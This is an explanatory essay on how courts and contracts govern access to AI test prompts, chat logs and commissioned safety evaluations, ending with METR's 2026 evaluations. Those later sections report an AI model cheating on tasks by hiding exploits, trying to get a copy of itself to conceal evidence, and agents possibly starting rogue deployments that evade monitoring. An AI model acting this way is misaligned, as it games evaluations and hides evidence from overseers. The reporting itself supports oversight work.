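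In California, music publishers had sued Anthropic because its model Claude reproduced song lyrics. The publishers had already handed over 4,659 records of prompts and outputs, which they said was everything they had relied on. Anthropic wanted the rest, including the system prompts, the date and time of each test, and the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary between runs. It argued that the publishers could hardly claim Claude produced lyrics easily if their examples had taken hundreds of failed attempts.

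In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with Martínez-Olguín that such tests are work product. She called waiver the closer question. The publishers had waived some protection by using their results in the complaint and in requests for an injunction, but they had cited them only as examples. It was too early to know how they would try to prove that Claude reproduced lyrics easily or on a massive scale. She therefore thought Anthropic's request was too broad, regardless of whether the prompts were fact or opinion work product.

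She also denied the request without prejudice and left Anthropic free to ask for the facts behind specific contentions or opinions. If one of the publishers' experts relied on these tests to testify that Claude gives out lyrics easily, Anthropic would have a much better argument for seeing the failures, since testifying experts must disclose their data.

### Prompts that no lawyer directed

Courts have been less consistent when the person typing was not a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that documents a defendant had made with an AI tool on his own initiative were not work product because they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy, even though he later sent them to his lawyers. Attorney-client privilege did not apply either, partly because user input was not confidential under the tool's terms, as Inside Class Actions explains.

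A New York state judge reached the opposite result in June 2026, ruling in favor of Recchio, a man representing himself. A lender had subpoenaed OpenAI for his prompts, uploads and outputs, and he objected that this would expose his legal research and strategy. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* reports that the judge protected the records as work product. The two results are easier to reconcile if the deciding factor is who was running the case, since Recchio was doing the work a lawyer would otherwise do.

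Even prompts without this protection may be withheld because they are irrelevant or too burdensome to review. In September 2025 a judge refused to give OpenAI and Microsoft the logs of an internal ChatGPT-based tool that Times employees used. The judge held that the logs were irrelevant to OpenAI's defence and would cost nearly $1 million and take three months to review, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Won't Order Production Of NYT's AI Chat Usage* (2025).

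### How many runs an opponent needs

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an opponent may have to run a prompt many times to see a rare output. If an output appears with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an output that appears in 1 of 200 runs, it takes 598 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

| How often the output appears | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance that 200 runs show nothing |
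|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | almost zero |
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 2% |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 98% |

These figures assume that the opponent has the exact prompt, the same settings and the same version of the model. If an opponent runs the 1-in-200 prompt 200 times and never gets the result, that does not show the original result was false, since this would happen more than a third of the time. OpenAI can automate 600 runs, so they would not be a serious burden. If the authors disclose a successful prompt and its settings, OpenAI can therefore estimate how often it works without seeing their failed attempts.

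Readers still need to know the number of failures to interpret the successes. Suppose a complaint contains four outputs that copy a book but omits the number of times the lawyers ran the prompt. If they ran it four times, the model probably copies the book about half the time or more, because a model that did so less than 47% of the time would produce four copies in four runs less than 5% of the time. If they ran it 200 times and got only those four copies, the rate is about 2%, and plausibly anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

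OpenAI could tell these two cases apart by rerunning the prompt. But rerunning would not help if the lawyers had tried 200 different prompts once each and published the four that worked. Those four might work nearly every time, and OpenAI's own runs would confirm this without revealing the other 196. Illman's objection is strongest here, because OpenAI cannot learn from repeated runs how much searching it took to find the prompts.

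Whether this matters depends on what the party is trying to prove. Peaslee argued that training on the newspaper's articles was itself infringement and, rightly, that "negative outputs don't disprove that". One long verbatim passage is good evidence that a model trained on the text, however many attempts it took. The authors' summaries are weaker evidence, since a model could learn a plot from reviews, and OpenAI might reasonably want to know how often ChatGPT got a book wrong.

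But a claim that copying takes "minimal prompting", or that readers will use ChatGPT instead of buying the newspaper, depends on how often the copying happens, so the failed attempts are also evidence. A judge could require a party making such a claim to say how many prompts it tried and how often each one worked, without revealing their wording. This would still protect most of what Martínez-Olguín wanted to protect.

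### When the model has been retired

Models disappear quickly from public use, though neither *Tremblay* order depended on whether the tested version still existed. In a letter about a related group of cases, OpenAI (2025) said that GPT-3.5 was the last model it had trained on books from LibGen, a library of pirated texts. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and, by its account, no longer offered it on ChatGPT by early 2023, so an author who sued later could not test it there.

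The developer may still have the old version's weights. If so, the duplicability rationale helps only the developer, which can rerun the authors' published prompts on that version. The authors can no longer run anything on it unless a judge orders the company to give them access.

If the weights are gone too, the authors' records may be the only evidence of how that version answered. OpenAI could then easily show that it had no substantial equivalent, which would greatly help it obtain fact work product. To obtain opinion work product, it would also have to show that the lawyers' thinking was at issue. Martínez-Olguín's classification therefore matters most when nobody can repeat the test.

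### Searching OpenAI's training data

Besides running their own tests, the authors and publishers could ask the court for access to OpenAI's records, and judges granted a lot of it. On January 27, 2025, the California court ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a dataset used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

In New York, OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect its training data in a secure room in San Francisco, an arrangement Wang called the "sandbox". The publishers began their inspection in October 2024, and both sides described the first weeks in a joint letter to her. The News Plaintiffs, as the newspapers and other publishers call themselves, reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI had refused to install some software and installed other software badly. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days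 in the room and found millions of their works, but did not know how many remained. They wanted OpenAI to search the data itself or admit what it had used.

OpenAI objected to the word "sandbox". It said it had set up a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), organized several hundred terabytes of text for the publishers to search, and installed hundreds of tools. It said the publishers' consultants had caused the disruptions by overloading the system with badly written searches, and that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly. It also said that answering the publishers' formal questions work by work would require almost 500 million responses.

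On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results on one of the two virtual machines. The publishers told Wang they had no reason to think this was deliberate, MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reported, but they had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the publishers had asked for, and denied that any files were lost, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*.

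Whoever was at fault, the publishers' experts had kept their results on a computer the other side controlled. The publishers could repeat the searches because the training data still existed, but they lost time and money. Evaluators who test a model on a developer's premises also risk losing their results unless they can take copies with them.

### Orders to produce chat logs

The same day van Keulen denied Anthropic access to the publishers' failed prompts, she ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million randomly chosen prompts and outputs from ordinary use of Claude. Half had to come from the weeks before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it.

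Van Keulen took the sample size from a standard formula. Both sides expected about 6 in every 100,000 records to be relevant and accepted a 95% confidence level, but they disagreed about the margin of error, which here is a percentage of the expected share. For an expected share *p* and margin *e*, the formula gives a sample of about 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *e*²). Anthropic's margin of 25% would have required about 1 million records, and the publishers' 5% about 25.6 million. Van Keulen chose 11.3%, which gives a sample of 5 million that should contain about 300 relevant records, give or take 34.

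Real conversations are better evidence of how often a model copies lyrics for its users than either side's tests. Anthropic can also use these conversations to challenge a claim that copying is common, so the failed prompts matter less. But the conversations give little information about how hard the publishers had to work to get their examples.

The New York publishers wanted the same kind of evidence on a larger scale. They first requested 1.4 billion ChatGPT logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI proposed 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million logs and offered to search them and produce the relevant conversations.

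On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Wang noted in *In re* that OpenAI had relied on van Keulen's formula to argue for its sample size, but had not explained why van Keulen's order to hand over the full 5 million was not also a guide. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*, OpenAI replied that the parties in that case had already agreed on production and were only settling how to do it. In its objection to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was out of all proportion to the needs of the case.

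District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that he thought she had properly weighed users' privacy against the logs' relevance, given the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and an existing order restricting who could see the material.

OpenAI complained in *Tremblay* that the authors were cherry-picking, and a court later refused to let OpenAI choose which logs to hand over. The two outcomes are legally consistent because lawyers wrote the authors' prompts for a lawsuit, while ChatGPT's users created the logs and OpenAI kept them in the course of business. Together, though, they let a party keep its failed tests secret while its opponent must hand over millions of unselected records.

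A random sample of 20 million conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that happens once in every 6.7 million conversations. This applies only to the conversations OpenAI sampled from, which left out temporary chats, deleted chats and business customers' accounts. The sample therefore cannot show how often ChatGPT copied articles in the excluded conversations.

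OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, over a thousand for each log. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI delivered a less heavily redacted version the following month. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and articles. Nobody testing ChatGPT today can see how it behaved without that filter, so the old logs are much better evidence of that behavior than any new test, and the uniqueness rationale applies to them almost perfectly.

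In the same order, Wang found that Vincent Monaco, who had testified on OpenAI's behalf about its data, had not been properly prepared. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows these cases, quotes the finding. Monaco testified again in April. In July, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

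The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege in their motion that OpenAI had searched its logs and training data for their articles while telling the court for two years that it had no practical way to do so. They also say that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers argue that the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up their articles online. If they are right, the sample is no longer random with respect to the conversations that matter most to them, and its size does not correct for that.

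These are one side's allegations. OpenAI has told the court that the 78 million logs come from the same pool of conversations as the sample and contain nothing new. The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to tell the jury that complete logs would have shown substantial copying of their work. Outsiders cannot easily judge the dispute because much of the testimony the motion relies on is blacked out in the public copy.

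## The Capital One breach report: a technical study commissioned through lawyers

In *Tremblay* the lawyers ran the tests themselves. A company can also have its lawyers hire a technical firm, then argue that the firm's report is work product because it was prepared for a lawsuit. An AI developer could commission a safety evaluation this way and refuse to give it to an injured customer who sues.

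When hackers steal customers' data, companies usually hire a forensic firm to find out how the intruders got in, and they have often done so through their lawyers. A company's engineers need the answer to fix the vulnerability, and its lawyers need it to defend the company, so judges have had to decide how to treat a report that serves both purposes. The best-known decisions concern the bank Capital One.

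### The contracts before and after the breach

On November 30, 2015, Capital One signed a general contract with the security firm Mandiant so that it could respond quickly to a breach. Under a statement of work dated January 7, 2019, Mandiant would help respond to incidents, analyze logs and malicious software, help with repairs and write a final report. Capital One paid a retainer from a fund for "business critical" expenses. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action*, the retainer covered 285 hours of work in 2019.

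That July, Capital One confirmed that a hacker had broken into its systems and taken data on roughly 100 million people in the United States. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on July 20, and on July 24 the bank and the law firm signed a letter agreement with Mandiant. The letter covered the same three kinds of work on the same payment terms, but Mandiant would now take directions from Debevoise and deliver its report to the firm. A July 26 addendum added penetration testing, in which security experts try to break into a system. Capital One announced the breach on July 29, and the first customer sued the next day. The court eventually combined more than 60 class actions, according to Stark (2020), a critic of what happened next.

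Mandiant issued its report on September 4. Debevoise passed it to the bank's legal department and board, and copies also reached about 50 employees, four financial regulators and the bank's auditor, Ernst & Young. The January retainer covered Mandiant's initial fees, and the bank paid the rest from its cybersecurity budget. In December the bank reclassified the fees as legal expenses.

The customers asked for the report, and on May 26, 2020, Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered Capital One to produce it. A month later, district judge Trenga (2020) upheld the order in *In re: Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. The law firm Severson & Werson reprints long passages of Anderson's order.

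### Would Mandiant have written the same report anyway?

Both judges applied a test that required the company to prove two things. First, a lawsuit was a real likelihood, not merely possible, when the consultant wrote the document. Second, the consultant would not have written essentially the same document without the prospect of a lawsuit.

Nobody disputed the first part of the test, because Capital One could expect lawsuits after losing the data of 100 million people. The bank lost on the second part. It argued that a report for business purposes would have focused on repairs, whereas its lawyers needed to know about causes that bore on legal liability. Trenga replied that the January statement of work already required Mandiant to find the causes. The two agreements covered identical services, and Mandiant had owed the bank this information before any lawyer was involved.

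Capital One also pointed to a report by its own cybersecurity staff as evidence of a separate business investigation. Trenga described that report as relatively short and somewhat conclusory. Nothing suggested that it resembled what Mandiant would have written without Debevoise's involvement.

The long list of recipients also counted against the bank because Anderson treated it as evidence of the report's purpose, though sharing the report did not by itself forfeit protection. Capital One had not explained why each person needed a copy, and staff had expected to use the report for legally required financial disclosures. Reclassifying the fees did not help, because Anderson looked at how the bank had categorized the retainer at the time of payment.

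Capital One's most ambitious argument was that the second part of the test should not apply once a lawsuit is foreseeable. If Trenga had agreed, a company could have withheld almost any study it made after a serious accident. He noted that the bank had accepted both parts of the test earlier in the case.

Because the report was not work product, Trenga did not have to decide whether the customers could have repeated Mandiant's investigation. That question comes up only after a company has shown that the rule protects its report. The customers' lawyers received the report under a protective order, which limits what they can do with it, so his ruling did not make it public.

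### Why Target and Experian kept their reports

The retailer Target ran two investigations after its breach. One Verizon team worked for the credit card brands, and Target handed over that team's report. Target's outside lawyers hired a second Verizon team to inform their legal advice, and the two teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation. Target also set up a task force that worked for the lawyers, at a time when the company already faced several lawsuits.

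In *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, Keyes (2015) let Target withhold most of the disputed material produced in its lawyers' investigation. The banks suing Target had the other report and the forensic images, which are exact copies of the contents of affected machines, so they could work out how the breach had happened. But he made Target hand over its chief executive's email updates to the board, because these dealt with the company's business interests.

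Experian, a credit reporting company, had only one report. It hired the law firm Jones Day as soon as it learned of its breach in September 2015, and Jones Day hired Mandiant. Guilford (2017) protected the report from disclosure in *In re Experian Data Breach Litigation*, even though Experian had a legal duty to investigate and had employed Mandiant before. He relied heavily on the fact that Experian's incident response team never received the full report. He reasoned that the team would have received it if the investigation had been mainly about repairs.

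The plaintiffs' expert also argued that it was no longer possible to examine Experian's live servers as they had been when Mandiant inspected them. This uniqueness argument failed on the facts because Mandiant had worked only from images of the servers, and the plaintiffs could obtain the same images and hire their own expert. Guilford added that the expense of doing so was not enough to overcome the protection.

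Trenga thought that Guilford had not examined in detail how Mandiant's earlier work for Experian differed from its work on the breach. That comparison decided *Capital One*, so *Experian* might have come out differently before Trenga. The legal standard also varies somewhat between regions, and Guilford's court, in California, does not ask whether the lawsuit was the main reason for a document or a secondary one.

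### Clark Hill, Rutter's and McMenamins

Clark Hill, a law firm, tried to follow Target's example after hackers stole and spread a client's confidential information in 2017. It said its usual security company, eSentire, had handled the business side of the investigation, while Duff & Phelps, a consultancy hired by its outside lawyers, had helped with the legal side. Boasberg (2021), in *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, did not believe this account. He saw no sign that eSentire had produced any findings, and its work seemed to stop just as Duff & Phelps arrived on site. Clark Hill had also shared the Duff & Phelps report, which included pages of advice on improving security, with its IT staff and the FBI.

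The firm had damaged its own case by refusing to answer questions about how the attack happened. It said that everything it understood about the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants. If that was true, there could not have been a second investigation. Boasberg ordered the firm to produce the report and answer the questions.

Rutter's, a chain of stores, lost for a different reason. It received alerts of suspicious activity in May 2019 and hired lawyers the same day. The next day, the lawyers brought in the forensic firm Kroll, whose contract was to find out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data. The magistrate judge in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, 2021) held that a company that did not yet know whether it had been breached could not have believed that a lawsuit was coming. Rutter's vice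 president of technology had testified that he was not contemplating one. He later declared that the report would have looked very different without the threat of litigation or the duty to notify affected people, but the judge gave this no weight because a duty to notify people is not a lawsuit.

Her standard was also stricter than Guilford's, as preparing for a lawsuit had to be the "primary motivating purpose" of the report.

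A 2023 decision about a ransomware attack on the company McMenamins went further. The court found that the report on the attack served a business purpose. It added that the plaintiffs would have been entitled to the report even if it had been work product, because it was the only meaningful analysis of the attack, as Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* explains. *Capital One* fits a wider pattern. By 2021, only a handful of companies had succeeded in protecting their breach investigations, according to McGuireWoods' *Another Company Loses a Data Breach Investigation Work Product Claim*. In *Privilege Under Fire*, the law firm Baker Donelson sees similar reasoning in a 2025 Australian decision against the health insurer Medibank.

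### Two AI evaluations commissioned through lawyers

These rulings are about hacked computers, so they apply to AI models only by analogy. Suppose a developer's published safety policy requires an outside test of a model's hacking ability before each release. The developer's law firm signs a contract with the evaluator that mentions possible lawsuits. The evaluator reports to the lawyers, who pass the report to the executives deciding whether to release the model.

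The developer would probably have to produce this report in a later lawsuit. The Virginia test requires the expected claim to follow an actual event, and before release nothing has gone wrong. The developer would also fail the second part of the test, because its own policy shows that the evaluation would have taken place anyway. Capital One's January statement of work was the same kind of evidence. The executives' use of the report is further evidence of a business purpose. The lawyers' own memo on what the findings mean for the company's liability would still be protected.

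In the second example, the model is already on sale. A warehouse worker's lawyers write to the developer to allege that an agent running on the model steered a forklift into him. The developer's lawyers hire an evaluator that has never worked for the company. They ask it whether the agent would do it again and which defects the worker is likely to allege. They keep the report to themselves.

This time there is an actual injury and claim. Whether the report is work product depends on what the developer would have done without the lawyers. If its safety team investigates serious accidents anyway, has investigated this one and has given the worker its findings, the lawyers' report would have a good chance of staying confidential, like Target's. If the developer promised to investigate every serious accident and the lawyers' study is its only investigation, its position is much closer to Clark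 Hill's.

Even if the report is work product, the worker can obtain its factual parts by showing a substantial need for them and no reasonable way of getting the equivalent. If the developer has kept the checkpoint, the logs and the surrounding software, and lets the worker's expert test them, it can argue, as Experian did with its server images, that the worker can get the equivalent without the report. A developer that has deleted the checkpoint can't make that argument. The worker might also face the separate rule on non-testifying experts, but the missing checkpoint would help him show the exceptional circumstances that rule requires.

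Saved weights may not be enough for a later expert to repeat an evaluation. Mandiant never touched Experian's live systems, but an evaluator might study an agent while it is running, with its accumulated memory and connections to other software. Repeating that study would require a record of the agent's whole state.

### What a second report can protect

Trenga rejected Capital One's complaint that his order was unworkable and suggested using different vendors, scopes of work or teams. The law firm Proskauer reads the decision as allowing a company to use the same consultant for a separate, protected study. An AI developer could have one evaluator test the model for its safety team and another advise its lawyers. The second evaluator's report, including the lawyers' questions and any opinions on who was at fault, would have a good chance of staying confidential.

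The first report, the model's logs and any tests from before the lawyers were involved would be open to discovery. Guilford said that he was not protecting a report Mandiant had written for Experian in 2013. The rule also would not protect a chief executive's updates to the board about the company's business interests, as Target found. A company cannot refuse to disclose a fact just because its lawyers' consultant discovered it.

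A company could abuse this arrangement by making the first report thin and putting everything important in the second. The plaintiff would have no way to tell how much the first report left out, but a judge could check by reading both in private, as Boasberg did with the Duff & Phelps report. The judge could ask whether engineers could have fixed the problem using only the first report. If not, they probably relied on the second as well, and it served a business purpose.

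Keeping the second report away from engineers can also keep them from learning about faults they need to fix. Experian's full report did not reach the people repairing its systems, which helped protect it from disclosure. If an AI developer's lawyers learned of a dangerous fault in a model, they should tell the safety team, but doing so would weaken their claim that the report was only for litigation. They could reduce this problem by describing the fault to the safety team without sharing their analysis of who was to blame.

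### Frank advice and the only study

The main argument for protection is that people will not investigate candidly if their words may be read out in court. An article on JD Supra argues that forensic firms should work without fear that a plaintiff's lawyer will misinterpret their reports, and that a statute should protect them. This fear already affects what companies write down. After reviewing the recent rulings, Greenberg Traurig advises companies to assume that communications with a forensic firm are not privileged, to give important updates by phone instead of email, and to review reports with the investigator live. A company that follows this advice leaves both its own engineers and its opponents a poorer record of what went wrong.

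Capital One's more practical objection was that the ruling would push companies either to stop keeping a security firm on retainer or to hire an unfamiliar one in the middle of an emergency. Companies could avoid that choice by using different scopes of work or separate teams, though a large bank can pay for two investigations much more easily than a small company can. AI developers would have the same problem, because an evaluator that already knows a developer's systems can start work sooner than a new one.

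But protection can hide the only study anyone made. If Clark Hill had won, its former client would have had neither the report nor an explanation of how the attack happened. Companies are also unlikely to stop investigating breaches if their reports lose protection, because they have to find a security hole to close it. Boasberg similarly found that Clark Hill would probably have investigated whether or not anyone sued.

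That reply is less convincing for AI evaluations before release, because a developer can usually sell a model without an outside evaluation and might skip one if the results could be disclosed. The judges' legal test partly addresses this by protecting only studies that would not have existed in much the same form without the lawsuit. But a developer that commissions a safety evaluation out of caution, rather than in response to a lawsuit, would normally have to hand it over. Protecting these evaluations might lead to more of them, but injured customers would then lose access to the evidence most likely to show what the developer knew before release.

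## METR's 2026 contracts with AI companies: the right to approve and the right to redact

Most outside evaluations of AI models never come up in a lawsuit, so the contract between the evaluator and the developer determines who may see the results. METR worked under two different contracts in the first half of 2026. For an industry-wide report on four AI companies, each company could redact its own confidential information, but none could stop METR from publishing. For an evaluation of an OpenAI model in June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for what it published.

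### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR described the idea for the industry-wide report, which was to assess each AI company as a whole at regular intervals, rather than one model at a time, and publish the combined results. Companies use their best models internally before they sell them, so an assessment timed to a product launch can come too late.

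Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. METR also used a questionnaire, and the companies shared non-public information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also drew on its own tests, public documents, incidents the companies had reported to it privately, and a separate exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the company's monitoring of its agents.

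Some of METR's conclusions depended on facts only the companies could supply. For example, METR thought monitoring an agent's written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed that reasoning to solve hard problems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included details of the models' architecture, tests of how well models performed without reasoning, and statements from the companies that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Outsiders can try similar tests on some public models, but they cannot check the statements about training.

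METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. One week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft and made clear that it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information. The report came out in May and ran to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

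METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it hard to shut down. It said the access it had received let it state this without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for instance, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities and the pressures it faced in training. METR still relied on company statements in the pilot, but it had much more evidence of its own to compare them with.

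### Redaction, notice and silent exit

The companies had no right of approval, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for review and approval. The companies could still redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves.

A company with a right to redact can withhold evidence but not the evaluator's judgment. If a company refused to release details of an incident that worried METR, METR could presumably still publish its view of the risk and note that important information was missing. With a right of approval, the company could block publication of that view too.

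During the week's notice, the companies could point out errors, prepare a public response and warn METR if the draft accidentally revealed a secret, but they had no control over the text. The risk is that companies use a comment period to apply informal pressure. METR reported making only minor edits that week, but outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final version.

The option to leave silently may have been the companies' most valuable right, because it lasted until a company approved the release of non-public information. METR prepared the private reports before then, so a company could read METR's findings and then leave. Shell had a similar advantage when it dropped two of its expert witnesses after they had written their reports.

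When companies leave an industry-wide report without readers being told, the report can be biased even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose METR assessed five companies and found serious monitoring failures at two, one of which then left. Readers would learn of failures at one company in four, when the real figure was two in five.

In practice, a smaller developer could have left unnoticed, but a company as large as Google or OpenAI could not, because its absence from a report on the industry would have stood out. METR could publish the number of companies that start the process, although in an industry this small journalists might soon work out which one had left.

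### The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version and access to the model's raw chain of thought. It also provided updated answers to key parts of the pilot's questionnaire and a guide to setting up the model in Codex, its software for coding agents.

The contract gave OpenAI more control than the pilot agreements had. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. The understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material was informal, though METR said it made no changes that it considered problematic.

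If OpenAI had ignored that understanding, it could therefore have blocked conclusions based on, for example, incidents it had described in confidence. METR could still have freely published the parts of its evaluation that depended only on information that had become public.

| | Frontier Risk Report | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What METR assessed | AI agents inside four companies | One model before its release |
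| Company's control over the text | Could redact or anonymize its own non-public facts | Had to approve the post |
| Could a company block a conclusion? | No | Yes, if it depended on non-public information |
| Review before publication | One week's notice of a draft | Review by legal and communications staff |

METR's overall judgment of Sol did depend partly on information from OpenAI. Its own measurement was inconclusive, so it used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also believed that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

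OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

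Approval therefore caused little difficulty for either side. METR's main conclusion suited OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to block it. METR also published some unflattering facts, including the model's record rate of cheating, which is some evidence that the review stayed within the informal understanding. It does not show what OpenAI would have done if METR had used confidential incidents to argue against releasing the model. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

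### Three estimates from the same runs

METR ran Sol on its standard set of software tasks using a ReAct harness, a simple program in which the model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. METR defined cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

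METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures, since the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *p* is the chance of success on tasks of length *t*, and *h* is the horizon, then *p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*k*, where *k* describes how steeply success falls with length.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a human 20 hours. It solves 30 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 40. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 43% if the evaluator discards them and 60% if they count as successes. With *k* = 1, the horizons are about 9, 15 and 30 hours. If success falls more slowly with task length (*k* = 0.5), they are about 4, 11 and 45 hours. The treatment of the cheating attempts therefore changes the horizon about threefold at *k* = 1 and twelvefold at *k* = 0.5.

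METR's real figures differ by even more:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR said that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The estimate therefore depends mostly on shorter tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

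Confidence intervals do not help a reader choose among the three rows. The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects uncertainty about the model's performance when METR counts cheating as failure, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. METR's modelling choices add further uncertainty, which Alexander Barry examined in a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*.

The best way to count cheating depends on what the estimate is for. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with a software project would reasonably count cheating as failure, because the work did not get done. Someone worried about what the model could do might find 11.3 hours too low, since the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. But any cheating that METR missed counted as success and raised the estimate. Counting cheating as success makes the least sense as a measure of software skill, though finding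 exploits is also a skill.

### What another evaluator could check

METR published enough for readers to see that its scoring decision mattered more than anything else in the measurement. It gave its definition of cheating, its standard rule, all three estimates and two examples. It also reported that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, it would have followed its usual method but misled almost all readers.

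A second evaluator checking the arithmetic would need a list of every run, with its task, the human time for that task, its score and whether METR marked the run as cheating. They would also need the analysis code, which METR normally makes available with its raw data.

To judge whether METR labelled the runs correctly, the evaluator would need the task instructions, the hidden tests and complete transcripts of all runs, including the commands the model ran and its intermediate submissions. Transcripts of only the runs marked as cheating would not reveal any cheating that METR missed. The raw chain of thought could help distinguish deliberate cheating from an honest misunderstanding of the rules, although models do not always write down what they are doing.

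OpenAI would probably have to consent to much of this. In 2025 METR removed some longer extracts of reasoning from its public report on GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, according to an online comment by METR employee Lucas Sato. Entire transcripts would reveal far more than those extracts.

None of these checks requires the model. But the evaluator would need the model to find out whether different wording would have reduced the cheating, and would have to use the same version and harness for a fair comparison. Anyone can run an equivalent test on the released model for as long as OpenAI offers it. Almost no one else can repeat the work METR did with the railfree version and the raw chain of thought, so the duplicability rationale covers only part of what METR did.

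Checking METR's overall judgment would also require the benchmark scores and incident descriptions that OpenAI supplied. A second evaluator could confirm all of METR's own calculations without forming an opinion on whether the model was safe to release.

### Redaction summary statements

At the top of the Frontier Risk Report, METR included what it calls a redaction summary statement, which said that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes almost the same sentence about OpenAI alone. METR has also commented on the redactions in Anthropic's own risk reports.

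Readers learn from such a statement that the evaluator saw the withheld material and still stands by its conclusions, which is much better than having no statement. Such statements also give the evaluator some leverage, because a company that insists on removing something important can expect the evaluator to say so publicly.

However, the evaluator alone decides what is important. METR acknowledged that this was subjective and that it mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It agreed to remove some interesting details that supported its main claims, and it did not qualify the statement. Readers with other questions might have needed those details. For example, an insurer might care about a monitoring failure that caused little harm, and another evaluator might want to know exactly how METR discovered it.

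A redaction summary statement also covers only information that the evaluator received and then removed. Readers cannot learn from it what a company never disclosed, whether another company left the process, or what the evaluator chose not to write.

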